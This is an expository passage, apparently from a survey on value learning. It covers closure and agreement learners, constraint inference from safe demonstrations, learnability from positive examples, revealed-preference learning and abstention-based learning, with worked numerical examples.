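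Assuming a constant reward helps because it leaves fewer unknowns than equations. If we watch the café-goer for ten hours, two actions in two states give 40 observed probabilities, and so 40 equations. If the reward can change every hour, there are 40 unknown rewards and 20 unknown values of V, so there are infinitely many solutions. If the reward stays constant, there are only 4 unknown rewards, so 24 unknowns in all. Most behaviour would then fit no constant reward, so data can show that the assumption is wrong, which they can't do for the choice of an anchor.

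The algorithm of Shehab and colleagues works backwards from the last step. It extends each period for as long as a single constant reward can explain it, then starts a new one. They prove that this finds, in polynomial time, a reward with the fewest possible switches. They also consider rewards built from a small number of unknown features, which amounts to finding a low-rank matrix, and use a convex approximation for that problem.

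The fixed choice model has already excluded the reversed reward −R, so neither assumption can bring it back. Simplicity is only needed to choose among rewards that differ by shaping. The answer still isn't unique, because adding the same constant to every reward changes neither the behaviour nor the number of switches. The person's real preferences may also have switched more often than the minimum. An agreement learner could use the same idea more cautiously by keeping every reward with at most, say, three switches and asserting only what all of them imply.

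## Can a learner keep to the smallest set of approved behaviour and still learn?

Even with the right choice model, a person's approvals don't determine what else they would approve. Under the smallest-set rule, a learner approves only the smallest acceptable set that contains the approved examples, so it may refuse nearly everything. How much it refuses depends mostly on its hypothesis class.

### Why the smallest set is safe

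Suppose a learner sets the heating for a person who accepts every temperature within some range and none outside it. Each value hypothesis is a range, such as 17 to 23 degrees. The person has approved 19, 20.5 and 22 degrees, so the learner approves only temperatures from 19 to 22, the smallest range that covers all three.

The overlap of several ranges is again a range, so this class is *closed under intersection*. In any such class, the smallest set containing the approved examples is the intersection of all the sets in the class that contain them. The true acceptable set also contains the examples, because the person approved only acceptable things, so the smallest set lies inside it. The learner therefore never approves anything unacceptable, however few examples it has. This holds only if the problem is realizable and the approvals are correct.

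Rejections don't change the smallest range. If the person rejects 25 degrees, the smallest range already excludes it. Intersecting only the sets that exclude 25 would give the same range, because the smallest range is one of those sets. The smallest-set rule therefore approves exactly what every hypothesis in the consistent set accepts.

A learner that accepts only temperatures within the range approved so far will refuse some acceptable ones. Suppose the approved temperatures and the next acceptable one are independent draws from the same continuous distribution over the acceptable range. After n approvals, the next draw falls outside the approved range only if it is the lowest or highest of all n + 1 draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the lowest and equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 2/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. On average, the learner refuses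 10% of acceptable cases after 19 approvals and 1% after 199.

The learner needs more examples when there are more dimensions. If acceptable conditions form a box in ten dimensions (temperature, humidity, noise and so on), a new case can fall outside the smallest box only if it is the most extreme so far in one of 20 directions. The expected share of refusals after n examples is therefore at most 20/(n + 1), so 199 examples are enough to bring it down to 10%. Peter Auer and Ronald Ortner proved in 2007 that, for every class closed under intersection, the number of examples the closure algorithm needs grows in proportion to 1/ε and only slightly faster than the *VC dimension* of the class. Here ε is the share of refusals we accept, and the VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the class can sort into acceptable and unacceptable in every possible way. The VC dimension is 2 for ranges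 and 20 for boxes in ten dimensions.

The safety guarantee doesn't depend on future cases resembling past ones, although the figure for refusals does. If the assistant searches the approved range for the temperature that costs least to maintain, it will pick an endpoint, which is also acceptable. A learner with a low error rate on typical cases lacks this protection, because a search may lead it to an atypical case.

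A slightly richer class can stop the learner from generalising from approvals alone. Suppose the person may have two comfortable ranges, one for sleeping and one for working. The class then contains every union of at most two ranges, counting a single temperature as a range, and it is not closed under intersection. After approvals at 18, 20 and 24 degrees, the true set might be 18 and everything from 20 to 24, or everything from 18 to 20 and 24. Those two sets share only the three approved temperatures. A learner that approves only what all consistent hypotheses accept would never approve a new temperature, no matter how many approvals the person gave. If the person also rejects 22, the gap between the two ranges must lie between 20 and 24, so the learner can approve everything from 18 to 20.

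### Learning without hearing "no"

People who demonstrate a task or go about their lives supply examples of what they accept, but few of what they reject. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold studied what a learner can achieve with such evidence. He had in mind children, who mostly hear correct sentences. In his model, the learner receives an endless list of examples in which every member of the set it is trying to learn eventually appears. After each example, it guesses what the set is. It *identifies* the set *in the limit* if all its guesses are correct from some point on, even if it doesn't know when it has reached that point.

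Gold found that even for some classes that look simple, no learner can identify every set in the class. Suppose an assistant has infinitely many possible actions, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and must learn which are acceptable. The class contains every finite set of actions and one infinite set, the set of all actions. Suppose a learner could identify every set in this class. We show it action 1 repeatedly until it names {1}, which it must eventually do because {1} is in the class. We then show it action 2 until it names {1, 2}, then action 3 until it names {1, 2, 3}, and so on. The full list contains every action, so it is a valid list of examples for the infinite set. But the learner changes its hypothesis infinitely often, so it does not identify that set.

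For this class, a learner following the smallest-set rule always guesses the finite set of actions seen so far. If the true set is finite, the learner eventually gets it right. If all actions are acceptable, it never reaches that conclusion, but it also never approves anything wrong. A learner that guesses "everything is acceptable" when the true set is finite can't discover its mistake from further approvals.

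Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which classes a learner can identify from positive examples. Each set in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite collection of its members that no strictly smaller set in the class contains in full. The theorem applies to classes that a computer can list and check, and it also requires a program that can list the tell-tales. For ranges of whole degrees, the two endpoints are a tell-tale, because any range that contains 18 and 23, for example, also contains everything in between. In Gold's class, the set of all actions has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of actions is itself a smaller set in the class.

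In the 1980s, the linguist Robert Berwick proposed the *subset principle* to address the same problem in language learning. If a learner's evidence fits two languages, one of which contains the other, the learner should guess the smaller. A child who guesses the larger language will keep hearing sentences that fit it and will have no reason to reconsider.

In this literature, a "conservative" learner changes its hypothesis only when an example contradicts it. Yudkowsky instead uses the word for concepts with a tight boundary. A learner that starts from "everything is acceptable" and never revises is conservative in the first sense, because no approval can contradict it. But the two senses are similar for learners that succeed. A conservative learner that identifies every set in its class never guesses a set that strictly contains the true one, because no approval would contradict that guess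 and the learner would never correct it. It might still temporarily guess a set that only partly overlaps the true one, which the closure algorithm on an intersection-closed class can't do.

### Inferring what a demonstrator avoids

Roboticists have applied similar reasoning to constraints, rules about where a robot may not go or what it may not do. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, found a way to get examples of forbidden behaviour from demonstrations that are all safe. They assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator wants to minimise, such as the length of the path, and that the demonstrator finds the best safe path. Any better path that breaks no known rule must then break an unknown one, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. The inference is weaker if the demonstrator's path may be up to 10% longer than the best one.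 After a demonstration of 11 kilometres, the learner can then be sure only that paths shorter than 10 kilometres are forbidden.

The method divides the space into cells. Every cell on a demonstrated path is safe, and every path that scores better on the task than the demonstration contains at least one unsafe cell. When a better-scoring path is long, it is hard to tell which cell is unsafe. Chou and colleagues learn more from each demonstration by changing only a short piece of it. If the better-scoring path enters only one cell that the demonstration doesn't, that cell must be unsafe.

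They illustrate this with a 5 × 5 grid containing a U-shaped unsafe region. At the start, any combination of the 25 cells could be unsafe, so there are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. The robot can move in eight directions and takes the shortest safe path. The table shows how many of these sets remain consistent with the evidence.

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
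| Using only the demonstrated paths | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using the cheaper paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three possibilities differ in which of two cells are unsafe. Every more efficient path that goes through one of these cells also goes through the other, so the learner can tell that at least one is unsafe but not which.

Chou and colleagues call a cell guaranteed unsafe if it is unsafe in every solution that fits the data. To test a cell, the program treats it as safe and searches for a solution that still fits the data. If none exists, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. This takes only one search per cell, so the program doesn't have to list all the solutions.

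How much the learner can discover this way depends on how far the robot moves in one step. Chou and colleagues prove that the learner can learn only about an outer shell of the unsafe region, no thicker than the longest step. To reach a cell deeper inside, the robot would have to stop in another unsafe cell first, and the learner couldn't tell which of the two made the path unsafe. If the robot moves in continuous time, the shell shrinks to the boundary. Parts of the shell may also stay unknown. When the goal is to minimize path length, for example, no path is shorter than a straight line, so a demonstration that runs straight along a wall gives the learner no information about the wall.

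### Few approvals or few prohibitions?

The smallest-set rule permits little because it allows only what is in every consistent *safe* set. The guaranteed unsafe set has the opposite effect. It is the intersection of all the consistent *unsafe* sets, so a robot that avoids only this set is forbidden very little. In the grid example, such a robot would treat both doubtful cells as safe, although at least one of them must be unsafe.

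In 2020, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed a different way of inferring few prohibitions. Their learner is given the reward and starts from a maximum-entropy model of what the demonstrator would do if nothing were forbidden. It then repeatedly adds the prohibition that makes the observed behaviour most probable, stopping when further prohibitions bring little improvement.

Suppose a park has four paths. The model gives paths A, B and C a probability of 33% each, and D, a long detour, 1%. A walker crosses the park 20 times and uses only A and B. Forbidding C would make each observed walk about one and a half times as probable, and the whole record about 3,000 times as probable. Also forbidding D would multiply the record's probability by only about 1.35. The learner would probably forbid C and leave D allowed, even though the walker never took D. A smallest-set learner that had to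 approve individual paths would approve neither C nor D.

Which error is worse depends on the application. A guide robot that wrongly forbids a path causes inconvenience, but one that wrongly allows a path may push someone into a pond. The principle of assuming as little as possible doesn't determine which error to avoid, because a learner can follow it by assuming either few prohibitions or few permissions.

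### Keeping both guarantees

A learner can also keep track of both what is guaranteed safe and what is guaranteed unsafe. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) describes the unsafe set by a formula with unknown parameters, for instance a box with unknown edges. It applies the agreement rule to constraints, so a state is guaranteed safe if every parameter value that fits the data makes it safe, and guaranteed unsafe if every such value makes it unsafe. A planner can then check whether any state is safe, unsafe or unsure.

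With the formula, the learner can draw conclusions about states that no path has visited. Suppose a shelf blocks a robot arm over a single unknown range of heights. The learner has inferred that 40 and 50 centimetres are blocked, and has seen the arm pass safely at 70. Then 45 is guaranteed unsafe, because it lies between two heights in the blocked range. A height of 80 is guaranteed safe, because a range containing both 50 and 80 would also contain 70. The learner can't tell whether 60 is safe. The earlier grid method could guarantee safety only for cells on demonstrated paths.

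The guarantee fails if the formula is too simple. If there is a second shelf at 80 centimetres, the learner will classify that height as safe and the arm will hit the shelf. Chou and colleagues suggest adding boxes one at a time until some combination fits the data, but they prove that the results are not guaranteed if there are fewer boxes than the true unsafe set needs. The data can't set an upper limit on how many boxes are needed, because part of the constraint may never have affected any demonstration. A designer who knows that ten boxes are enough can use ten and keep the guarantee, but the learner will then be able to guarantee fewer states as safe or unsafe.

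*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) relaxes the assumption that the learner knows the cost exactly. It also requires less of the demonstrator, whose path need only be better than any permitted small variation of it. If a small change to such a path would lower the cost, some constraint must forbid that change. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard tool of optimisation theory, express this as equations and inequalities, which the learner solves for the constraint and the cost together. The learner gives a guarantee about a state only if every solution gives the same result for that state. Chou and colleagues used the method to learn constraints in spaces of up to 23 dimensions for simulated robot arms and quadrotors.

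### The convex hull of safe behaviour

All three methods require a good deal of information about what the demonstrators wanted. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that removes this requirement. The demonstrators may have different goals, all unknown to the learner, and may pursue them poorly, as long as they all obey the same constraints.

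The method summarises each way of behaving by its *feature expectations*, the average discounted totals of certain measurable quantities. For a driver, these might include time spent in the fast lane, time spent close behind another car, and the number of crashes. A constraint limits a weighted sum of these totals. If two drivers stay within that limit, so does anyone whose totals lie between theirs, because the average of two numbers below a limit is also below it. CoCoRL therefore approves the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, which is every way of behaving whose feature expectations are a weighted average of those demonstrated, and Lindner and colleagues prove that all of it is safe.

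Suppose the only relevant feature is the share of time a driver spends in the fast lane rather than the slow lane, and the demonstrators spent between 10% and 40% of their time in the fast lane. The convex hull is the range from 10% to 40%, as in the heating example. A driver who never uses the fast lane falls outside it, even though we might think this driver is safer. CoCoRL doesn't assume that less time in the fast lane is better, and the data don't rule out a limit on time in the slow lane.

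The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains the demonstrations, and the overlap of convex sets is convex, so CoCoRL is the closure algorithm for convex sets. According to a second theorem, no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for every policy outside the hull there are rewards and constraints under which all the demonstrations were optimal and that policy is unsafe. A learner would need a further assumption to approve any policy outside the hull.

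The fast-lane example helps show why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't replace this method. Suppose that drivers enjoy the fast lane but may spend at most 40% of their time there on average, so their best option is to spend exactly 40%. A learner that doesn't account for the limit can make this mixture optimal only with a reward that values both lanes equally. But under that reward, driving in the fast lane all the time is also optimal, and it breaks the limit. A shared penalty for the fast lane doesn't help either. If one driver gains 1 point per minute there and another gains 5, the penalty would have to be exactly 1 point per minute for the first driver and 5 for the second.

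Keeping to the hull is useful only if the hull grows large enough. Lindner and colleagues prove that it does if the demonstrators either behave optimally or choose better behaviour with higher probability, and if the new task comes from the same distribution as theirs. The best safe policies for linear rewards lie at corners of the true safe set, and with enough demonstrators every corner that matters will appear. But there can be very many corners, typically of the order of n to the power d/2 for n constraints and d features.

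The researchers tested CoCoRL in 10 × 10 grid worlds, where the agent earned rewards at 20 goal cells and had limits on how often it could visit 10 others. Over 100 random runs, CoCoRL always produced safe policies and approached the best safe result as it received more demonstrations. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning all broke the constraints, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards. An idealised imitator, which chose the best of the demonstrated policies for each new reward, did as well as CoCoRL at first, but when the researchers changed how actions worked in the grid, only CoCoRL of the two stayed safe.

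CoCoRL also controlled a simulated car at a four-way intersection, where it drove safely and earned high rewards after about 200 synthetic demonstrations. It could go straight across after seeing only left and right turns, and it stayed safe among aggressive drivers after learning among defensive ones. The comparison method usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward. When the hull was small, CoCoRL's search occasionally found no policy inside it, and the car fell back on waiting in front of the intersection forever, which was safe but earned no reward.

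CoCoRL depends on a suitable list of features, supplied by the designer. It also needs every demonstration to be safe.

### When the learner has to answer

Some systems have to produce an answer every time, unlike a car, which can wait at an intersection. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees one correct answer to each training question and must then answer new questions. A question may have millions of correct answers, and the learner needs to give only one. Developers face this problem when they fine-tune a language model on good answers written by experts. The value hypotheses here are reward functions that specify which answers are correct.

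Maximum likelihood, a common approach, chooses the model under which the observed answers are most probable. Joshi and colleagues show that it can fail with only two hypotheses and two possible answers, 0 and 1. One hypothesis accepts only 0 and the other accepts both. If the first is true, every demonstration is 0, which the second also allows. Maximum likelihood fits the answers it has seen, but on a new question it may follow the second hypothesis and answer 1. More data doesn't help if most questions at test time are new. The smallest-set rule answers 0, which both hypotheses accept.

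The failure persists even if we require the model to spread its probability evenly over all the answers that a hypothesis accepts. Suppose 11 answers to a question are correct, and a rival hypothesis accepts 10 answers, only one of which is correct. If the demonstrator always gives that shared answer, the rival fits the data better, because it gives the answer a probability of 1/10 while the correct hypothesis gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood then chooses the rival because its set has fewer answers, and answers correctly only 10% of the time. The closure algorithm instead looks for a set that lies inside every consistent set, which here contains only the shared answer.

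There may be no answer that all consistent hypotheses accept. Joshi and colleagues first consider a learner that gives a common answer when there is one and otherwise takes a majority vote. Whenever there is no common answer, the next demonstration must contradict at least one hypothesis, so if the class has N hypotheses, this learner makes at most N − 1 mistakes. That limit can be large, and for some classes the learner makes nearly half that many mistakes.

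A better learner gives each hypothesis a weight, which is 1 at the start, and chooses the answer whose supporters have the greatest total weight. It then sees a correct answer, but nobody says whether its own answer was correct. It updates the weights as follows:

- A hypothesis that rejects the demonstrated answer gets weight 0.
- A hypothesis that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own answer has its weight doubled.
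- All other weights stay the same.

The total weight never rises, because the learner chose the answer with the most support. The hypotheses that accept only that answer therefore weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstrated one, and the first group's loss of all its weight makes up for the doubling of the second. The true hypothesis doubles in weight at every mistake. After M mistakes it weighs 2^M, which can't exceed the total of N, so M is at most log₂ N. With 1,024 hypotheses the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, compared with a bound of 1,023 for the majority rule. A modified version that may give three answers each time, and needs only one to be correct, makes at most 5.

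This learner guesses when the hypotheses disagree, so it loses the guarantee that it never approves anything wrong. It is guaranteed only to make few wrong guesses. The bound counts all mistakes equally, so the 10 mistakes might include serious ones.

### Where the closure algorithm gets stuck

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a related task, in which a language model proposes several answers to a prompt and the learner selects one. Each answer is either good or bad, and has at least a fixed probability γ of being good. If γ is 25%, a pool of 12 answers has at least about a 97% chance of containing a good one. In training, the learner sees pools with the good answers marked.

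Hanneke and colleagues use three examples to find out which strategies work. In the first, every prompt has two possible answers. Answer 0 is always good, while answer 1 may be good or bad, independently for each prompt. Nobody can learn from a finite sample which prompts make answer 1 good, so the VC dimension of the class is infinite. The learner can still succeed by choosing answer 0 if the pool contains it and answer 1 otherwise, since answer 1 must then be good if anything in the pool is. This strategy needs no training data. A learner that adopts any reward function that fits the data might choose answer 1 on every new prompt and always be wrong.

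In Hanneke and colleagues' second example, the possible answers to a prompt form an ordered list, and those up to some unknown cut-off, which varies by prompt, are good. Suppose there are five answers, so the cut-off could be anything from 1 to 5, and the pool for a new prompt contains answers 3 and 4. If we assume that the pool contains a good answer, cut-offs 1 and 2 are impossible. Cut-offs 3, 4 and 5 all make answer 3 good, so the learner selects it. Hanneke and colleagues call this strategy pessimism and identify it with the closure algorithm, which discards the hypotheses under which the whole pool is bad and then accepts only answers that are good under every remaining hypothesis.

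A learner that judged every answer yes or no before looking at the pool would have to guess the cut-off for each new prompt. If the list were long and the pool contained only the answers on either side of the cut-off, the learner would misjudge about half of them. Hanneke and colleagues note that their argument doesn't cover a learner that scores answers by degree. In this example, such a learner would succeed by preferring earlier answers.

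Pessimism fails in the third example. The hypothesis class is the same as in the first, except that on one unknown prompt the answers swap roles, so answer 1 is certainly good and answer 0 may be bad. The learner now sees a new prompt with both answers in the pool. Answer 1 may be bad if the prompt is ordinary, and answer 0 may be bad if it is the exceptional one. Neither answer is good under every remaining hypothesis, so the closure algorithm rejects both, although at least one is good.

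A less pessimistic learner would do well here by choosing answer 0 unless the training data had shown that the current prompt was the exception. If the exceptional prompt is common, it will probably appear in training, and if it is rare, overlooking it does little harm. This argument doesn't work for a pessimistic learner, which ignores how often a hypothesis would matter. On every new prompt, it counts the possibility that this prompt is the exception against answer 0, even though only one prompt can be the exception.

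Hanneke and colleagues introduce the *alignment dimension* to determine which classes are learnable. A triple consists of a prompt and two possible answers. A class shatters d triples if, for each of the 2^d ways of picking one answer from every triple, it contains a reward function that makes the picked answers good and the others bad. The alignment dimension is the largest number of triples that the class can shatter. It is 0 in the first example because answer 0 is never the bad one of the pair, and 0 in the second because an earlier answer is never worse than a later one. It is 1 in the third because either answer to a single prompt can be the good one, but two prompts can't both be the exception. Their main result is that, if the true reward function is in the class, a learner can succeed exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. "Succeed" means that after enough training the learner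 selects a good answer with a probability as close to 1 as we like.

The theorem's learner runs a tournament. In training, it picks two answers from each pool and keeps the pair only if one is good and the other bad. It learns from these pairs to predict which of two answers is the good one. At test time, it compares every pair in the pool, gives the winner of each comparison a point, and selects an answer with the most points.

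Suppose a pool of 12 contains 3 good answers and 9 bad ones, and the learner judges every mixed pair correctly. Each good answer beats all 9 bad ones, so it scores at least 9 points. A bad answer can beat only the other bad ones, so it scores at most 8. A good answer therefore wins, however the learner judges pairs of two good answers or two bad ones. The learner never has to decide whether an answer is good in itself, which would have been impossible in the first example.

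Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training pools needed is proportional to k²(d + log(1/δ))/ε. Here k is the size of each pool, d is the alignment dimension, ε is the accepted rate of bad selections, and δ is the accepted probability that training fails. Hanneke and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible. They also leave open what happens when people say only which of two answers they prefer, without marking either as good.

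## When do all the remaining hypotheses agree, and how fast does disagreement shrink?

People often reveal their values by choosing between options, without marking either as acceptable. The agreement rule suits this kind of evidence. A learner that follows it asserts that x is at least as good as y if and only if

u(x) ≥ u(y) for every utility function u in the consistent set.

If every hypothesis puts x at or above y, and y at or above z, then every hypothesis also puts x at or above z. The assertions therefore form a ranking with gaps wherever the hypotheses disagree. This is a partial order, or a preorder if it contains ties.

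In a realizable problem, with the right choice model and no mistakes in the evidence, every assertion is true, because the true hypothesis is in the consistent set and the learner asserts only what all the hypotheses in that set imply. A new observation can remove hypotheses but never add them, so the learner may add comparisons to its ranking but never has to retract one. In the journey example, the first choice raised the lower limit on w to 1/3, which let the learner rank (5, 1) above (1, 2), and no later choice could reverse that.

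If the evidence rules out every hypothesis, the condition above holds for every pair, so the learner would assert both that x is better than y and that y is better than x. A designer has to check whether any hypotheses remain and, if none do, treat that as a sign that the hypothesis class or the choice model is wrong.

### What purchases reveal

Economists have long reasoned this way about shopping. Suppose fruit and bread both cost £1 a unit, and a shopper with £10 buys 6 units of fruit and 4 of bread, written (6, 4). If the shopper always buys the best affordable bundle, (6, 4) is at least as good as anything that costs £10 or less. If more of both goods is always better, (6, 4) is strictly better than (3, 6), which costs only £9, because the shopper could have bought (3, 6) plus a little more of both.

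The next day fruit costs £2 and bread £1, and the shopper spends £12 on (3, 6). The bundle (1, 10) would also have cost £12, so (3, 6) is at least as good. Therefore (6, 4) is better than (1, 10), although the shopper never had the chance to choose between them.

The bundle (7, 5) is better than (6, 4) because it has more of both goods. The bundle (8, 3) has more fruit but less bread than (6, 4), and it was too expensive on both days. The learner must abstain on this second comparison because some utility functions that fit both purchases rank (8, 3) above (6, 4) and others rank it below.

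Sydney Afriat proved that if any increasing utility function fits a finite set of purchases, then an increasing, concave and piecewise linear one fits too (as summarised in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012). Concave means, roughly, that each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before. A learner can therefore assume concavity and still explain every record that some increasing utility function fits, but no finite record of this kind could show that the assumption was wrong.

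### From fitting purchases to predicting them

A utility function that fits all past purchases may predict the next one badly. Zadimoghaddam and Roth note that the usual methods for constructing such functions produce one that takes about as much space to write down as the data, which is a sign of overfitting. Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra showed in 2006 that the class of increasing, concave utility functions is too rich for any method to guarantee accurate predictions from a finite number of purchases. This holds when prices and budgets may follow any distribution, however much computing power the method uses.

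This result also limits agreement learners. Suppose one were guaranteed to abstain on at most 5% of new purchases. If it guessed in those cases instead, it would be a predictor that is wrong at most 5% of the time. No predictor can have that guarantee for this class, so no agreement learner can be guaranteed to abstain rarely. The answers it gives are still correct, but it may abstain on most new purchases indefinitely.

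With a narrower class of hypotheses, disagreement shrinks at a known rate. Zadimoghaddam and Roth study linear utilities, in which each good has a fixed value per unit and the shop has one unit of each. The buyer starts with the good that offers the most value per pound, then moves to the next best, until the money runs out. Suppose coffee costs £3 and tea £2, and the buyer takes all the coffee but only some of the tea. Coffee must then be worth at least 1.5 times as much as tea. On another day coffee costs £5 and tea £2, and the buyer takes all the tea first, so coffee is worth at most 2.5 times as much as tea. If coffee later costs 1.2 times as much as tea, every remaining hypothesis implies that the buyer will take coffee first. If coffee costs twice as much as tea, the hypotheses disagree about which the buyer will take first.

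Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound like these for every pair of goods. Suppose a stretch of price ratios just below the true value ratio is wide enough that an informative day falls in it with probability q. The chance that none of m days does so is (1 − q)^m. Once one does, the gap between the lower bound and the true ratio is no wider than the stretch. With n goods there are about n² bounds, so for an error rate of δ the algorithm needs a number of purchases proportional to (n²/δ) × ln(n²/δ). For ten goods and an error rate of 5%, this is about 15,000, before a constant factor. The algorithm always makes a prediction, using any values inside the bounds. But the proof shows that the hypotheses rarely disagree about what the buyer will do, so it also limits abstentions by a learner that predicts only when they agree.

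Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced the requirement to d/ε for d goods and an error rate of ε, again up to a constant, and proved that no learner can do better. For the same ten goods, d/ε is 200. Their learner outputs a single utility function, however, and the bound limits only its wrong predictions. A learner that has to abstain whenever any two hypotheses disagree may need more data. They also compared four classes:

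| Utility function | Purchases needed at random prices | Purchases needed at chosen prices |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d/ε | nd |
| Value per unit falls in up to κ steps (of known length, for random prices) | κd/ε | nκd |
| Constant elasticity of substitution (elasticity known, for random prices) | d/ε | A constant number |
| Leontief (goods useful only in fixed proportions) | A constant number | A constant number |

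The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and n is the number of binary digits in each unknown parameter. At chosen prices, the seller sets prices to learn as much as possible and recovers the utility function exactly. The Leontief case takes only one purchase, because someone who wants two slices of bread with each slice of cheese will buy them in that proportion at any price.

### Convergence without a formula

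A learner doesn't need a formula for a person's preferences if it knows in which direction things get better. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) consider an experimenter who offers a person one pair of options after another and, after each answer, picks some preference that fits all the answers so far. They ask when these fitted preferences approach the person's real one.

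Continuity, meaning that very similar options have similar standing, does not guarantee that disagreement shrinks as the data grow. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the person always prefers the larger one, and the experimenter asks only about fractions strictly between 0 and 1. If the smallest fraction tested is 0.01, a continuous utility function can fit every answer and still rise so sharply between 0.01 and 0 that it ranks 0 above 1. Testing smaller fractions only moves the spike closer to 0. A fitted utility can also swing through every level from worst to best between tested points. Chambers and colleagues prove that for any continuous preference, the experimenter could choose fitted preferences that approach total indifference as the data grow. But if the experimenter had all the infinitely many answers, only the true preference would fit.

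The trouble disappears if the person's preference and all the fitted ones are also *monotone*, meaning that an option with more of every good thing is better. Suppose the person prefers x to y. As the tested options fill the space, the experimenter will eventually ask about a pair in which the first option is slightly worse than x in every respect and the second is slightly better than y. The person chooses the first. Since x is better than the chosen option and y is worse than the rejected one, any monotone preference that fits this answer must also rank x above y, which rules out the spike near 0.

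Chambers and colleagues prove that when people choose between quantities of goods, every sequence of continuous, monotone preferences that fit the data converges to the true one as the data grow. This holds even if choosing x over y shows only that x is at least as good. A further theorem doesn't assume that the person has such a preference. As the answers accumulate, either no continuous, monotone preference fits them, or the greatest distance between any two that fit shrinks to zero. Under these conditions, an agreement learner's hypotheses either become almost identical or run out, and if they run out, the designer learns that the assumption was wrong.

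Even without the scoring formula, monotonicity lets the learner rank (5, 1) above (1, 2), because (5, 1) is at least as good as (4, 1), the traveller chose (4, 1) over (2, 2), and (2, 2) is at least as good as (1, 2). The formula scores (10, 1) at 1 + 9w and (2, 4) at 4 − 2w, so (10, 1) wins for every weight w between 1/3 and 3/5. Monotonicity alone doesn't settle that pair, so a learner without the formula must wait for more choices, and the convergence theorems do not give the number it will need.

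Monotonicity is also an assumption about values. It is reasonable for money or speed, but Chambers and colleagues note that it makes little sense when families choose among schools, because every family would have to rank the schools in the same order.

### Why fitted utilities need extra care

Many systems work with utilities rather than rankings, and a sequence of fitted utilities can converge to the wrong preferences even if the ranking is right at every step. Suppose that after k observations a learner assigns utility 5 + 2/k to curry, 5 + 1/k to soup and 5 to salad. For any k, these utilities rank all dishes and lotteries exactly as the utilities 2, 1 and 0 do. But as k grows, all three approach 5, and equal utilities represent a diner who doesn't care what to eat.

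Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, give an example of this kind and show that a natural precaution, keeping the overall size of the utility vector fixed, doesn't prevent it. For lotteries over money, setting utility to 0 for the smallest possible sum and 1 for the largest does prevent it. They prove that under this convention the utilities converge whenever the preferences do, for expected utility and several more general theories of choice under uncertainty.

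They also give a rate for people who choose in line with their preference more often than against it. The data needed grow quickly with the number of attributes, d. In one of their two settings, halving the guaranteed error takes about 4^d times as many choices, or 64 times as many for three attributes.

### When the learner must also estimate where actions lead

In sequential behaviour, the consistent set depends on both the dynamics and the person's policy. The learner usually has to estimate both from limited data, so it can't be sure which rewards are in the set, but it can bound the set between two estimates. The *inner* estimate contains the rewards that fit the behaviour under every plausible account of the dynamics and policy, and the *outer* estimate contains those that fit under at least one.

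Consider a commuter who knows how reliable the bus is and takes it every day. Arriving on time is worth 1 point and arriving late 0. Walking always gets the commuter there on time, but the effort takes away c points. If the bus is punctual with probability p, taking it is worth p on average and walking is worth 1 − c. Since the commuter takes the bus, c must be at least 1 − p. The learner has seen the bus arrive on time on 80 days out of 100, so any p from about 0.71 to 0.87 is plausible. The inner estimate is then every c of at least 0.29, and the outer estimate is every c of at least 0.13.

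A learner should apply the agreement rule to the outer estimate to avoid wrong answers. For example, this commuter would rather take another bus, known to be punctual 90% of the time, than walk if c is at least 0.1. That holds throughout the outer estimate, so the learner can predict that the commuter would take the bus. For a bus that is punctual 75% of the time, c must be at least 0.25. Every c in the inner estimate meets this condition, but a prediction based on it could still be wrong. If p is really 0.8 and c is 0.22, the commuter takes the usual bus but would walk rather than take the other one.

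After 10,000 days with the same share of punctual buses, the two limits would be about 0.192 and 0.208. With more data, the inner and outer estimates converge on the true consistent set, which still contains every reward that differs only by shaping. But if the person never visits some state, the data provide no evidence about behaviour there, and the gap may never close.

### Choosing the questions

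Disagreement shrinks much faster if the learner can pick the questions. In the journey example, the weight w lies between 1/3 and 3/5, an interval 0.267 wide with its midpoint at 7/15. To halve the interval, the learner can ask the traveller to choose between two journeys that score the same at the midpoint, such as (9, 1), which scores 1 + 8w, and (1, 8), which scores 8 − 7w. If the traveller picks (9, 1), w is at least 7/15, and otherwise it is at most 7/15. Five such questions reduce the width to 0.267/32, or about 0.008. If the questions split the interval at random points instead, it would take about 63 of them to reach the same width on average.

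With each halving, the learner learns one more binary digit of w. Balcan and colleagues therefore need about nd chosen purchases to learn a linear utility, which has d values of n digits each.

Often a learner must handle whatever cases come up, in any order. In the KWIK framework, which is meant for this situation, the learner abstains and asks a human whenever its hypotheses disagree. Wrong answers aren't allowed, so the learner's performance depends on how often it abstains.

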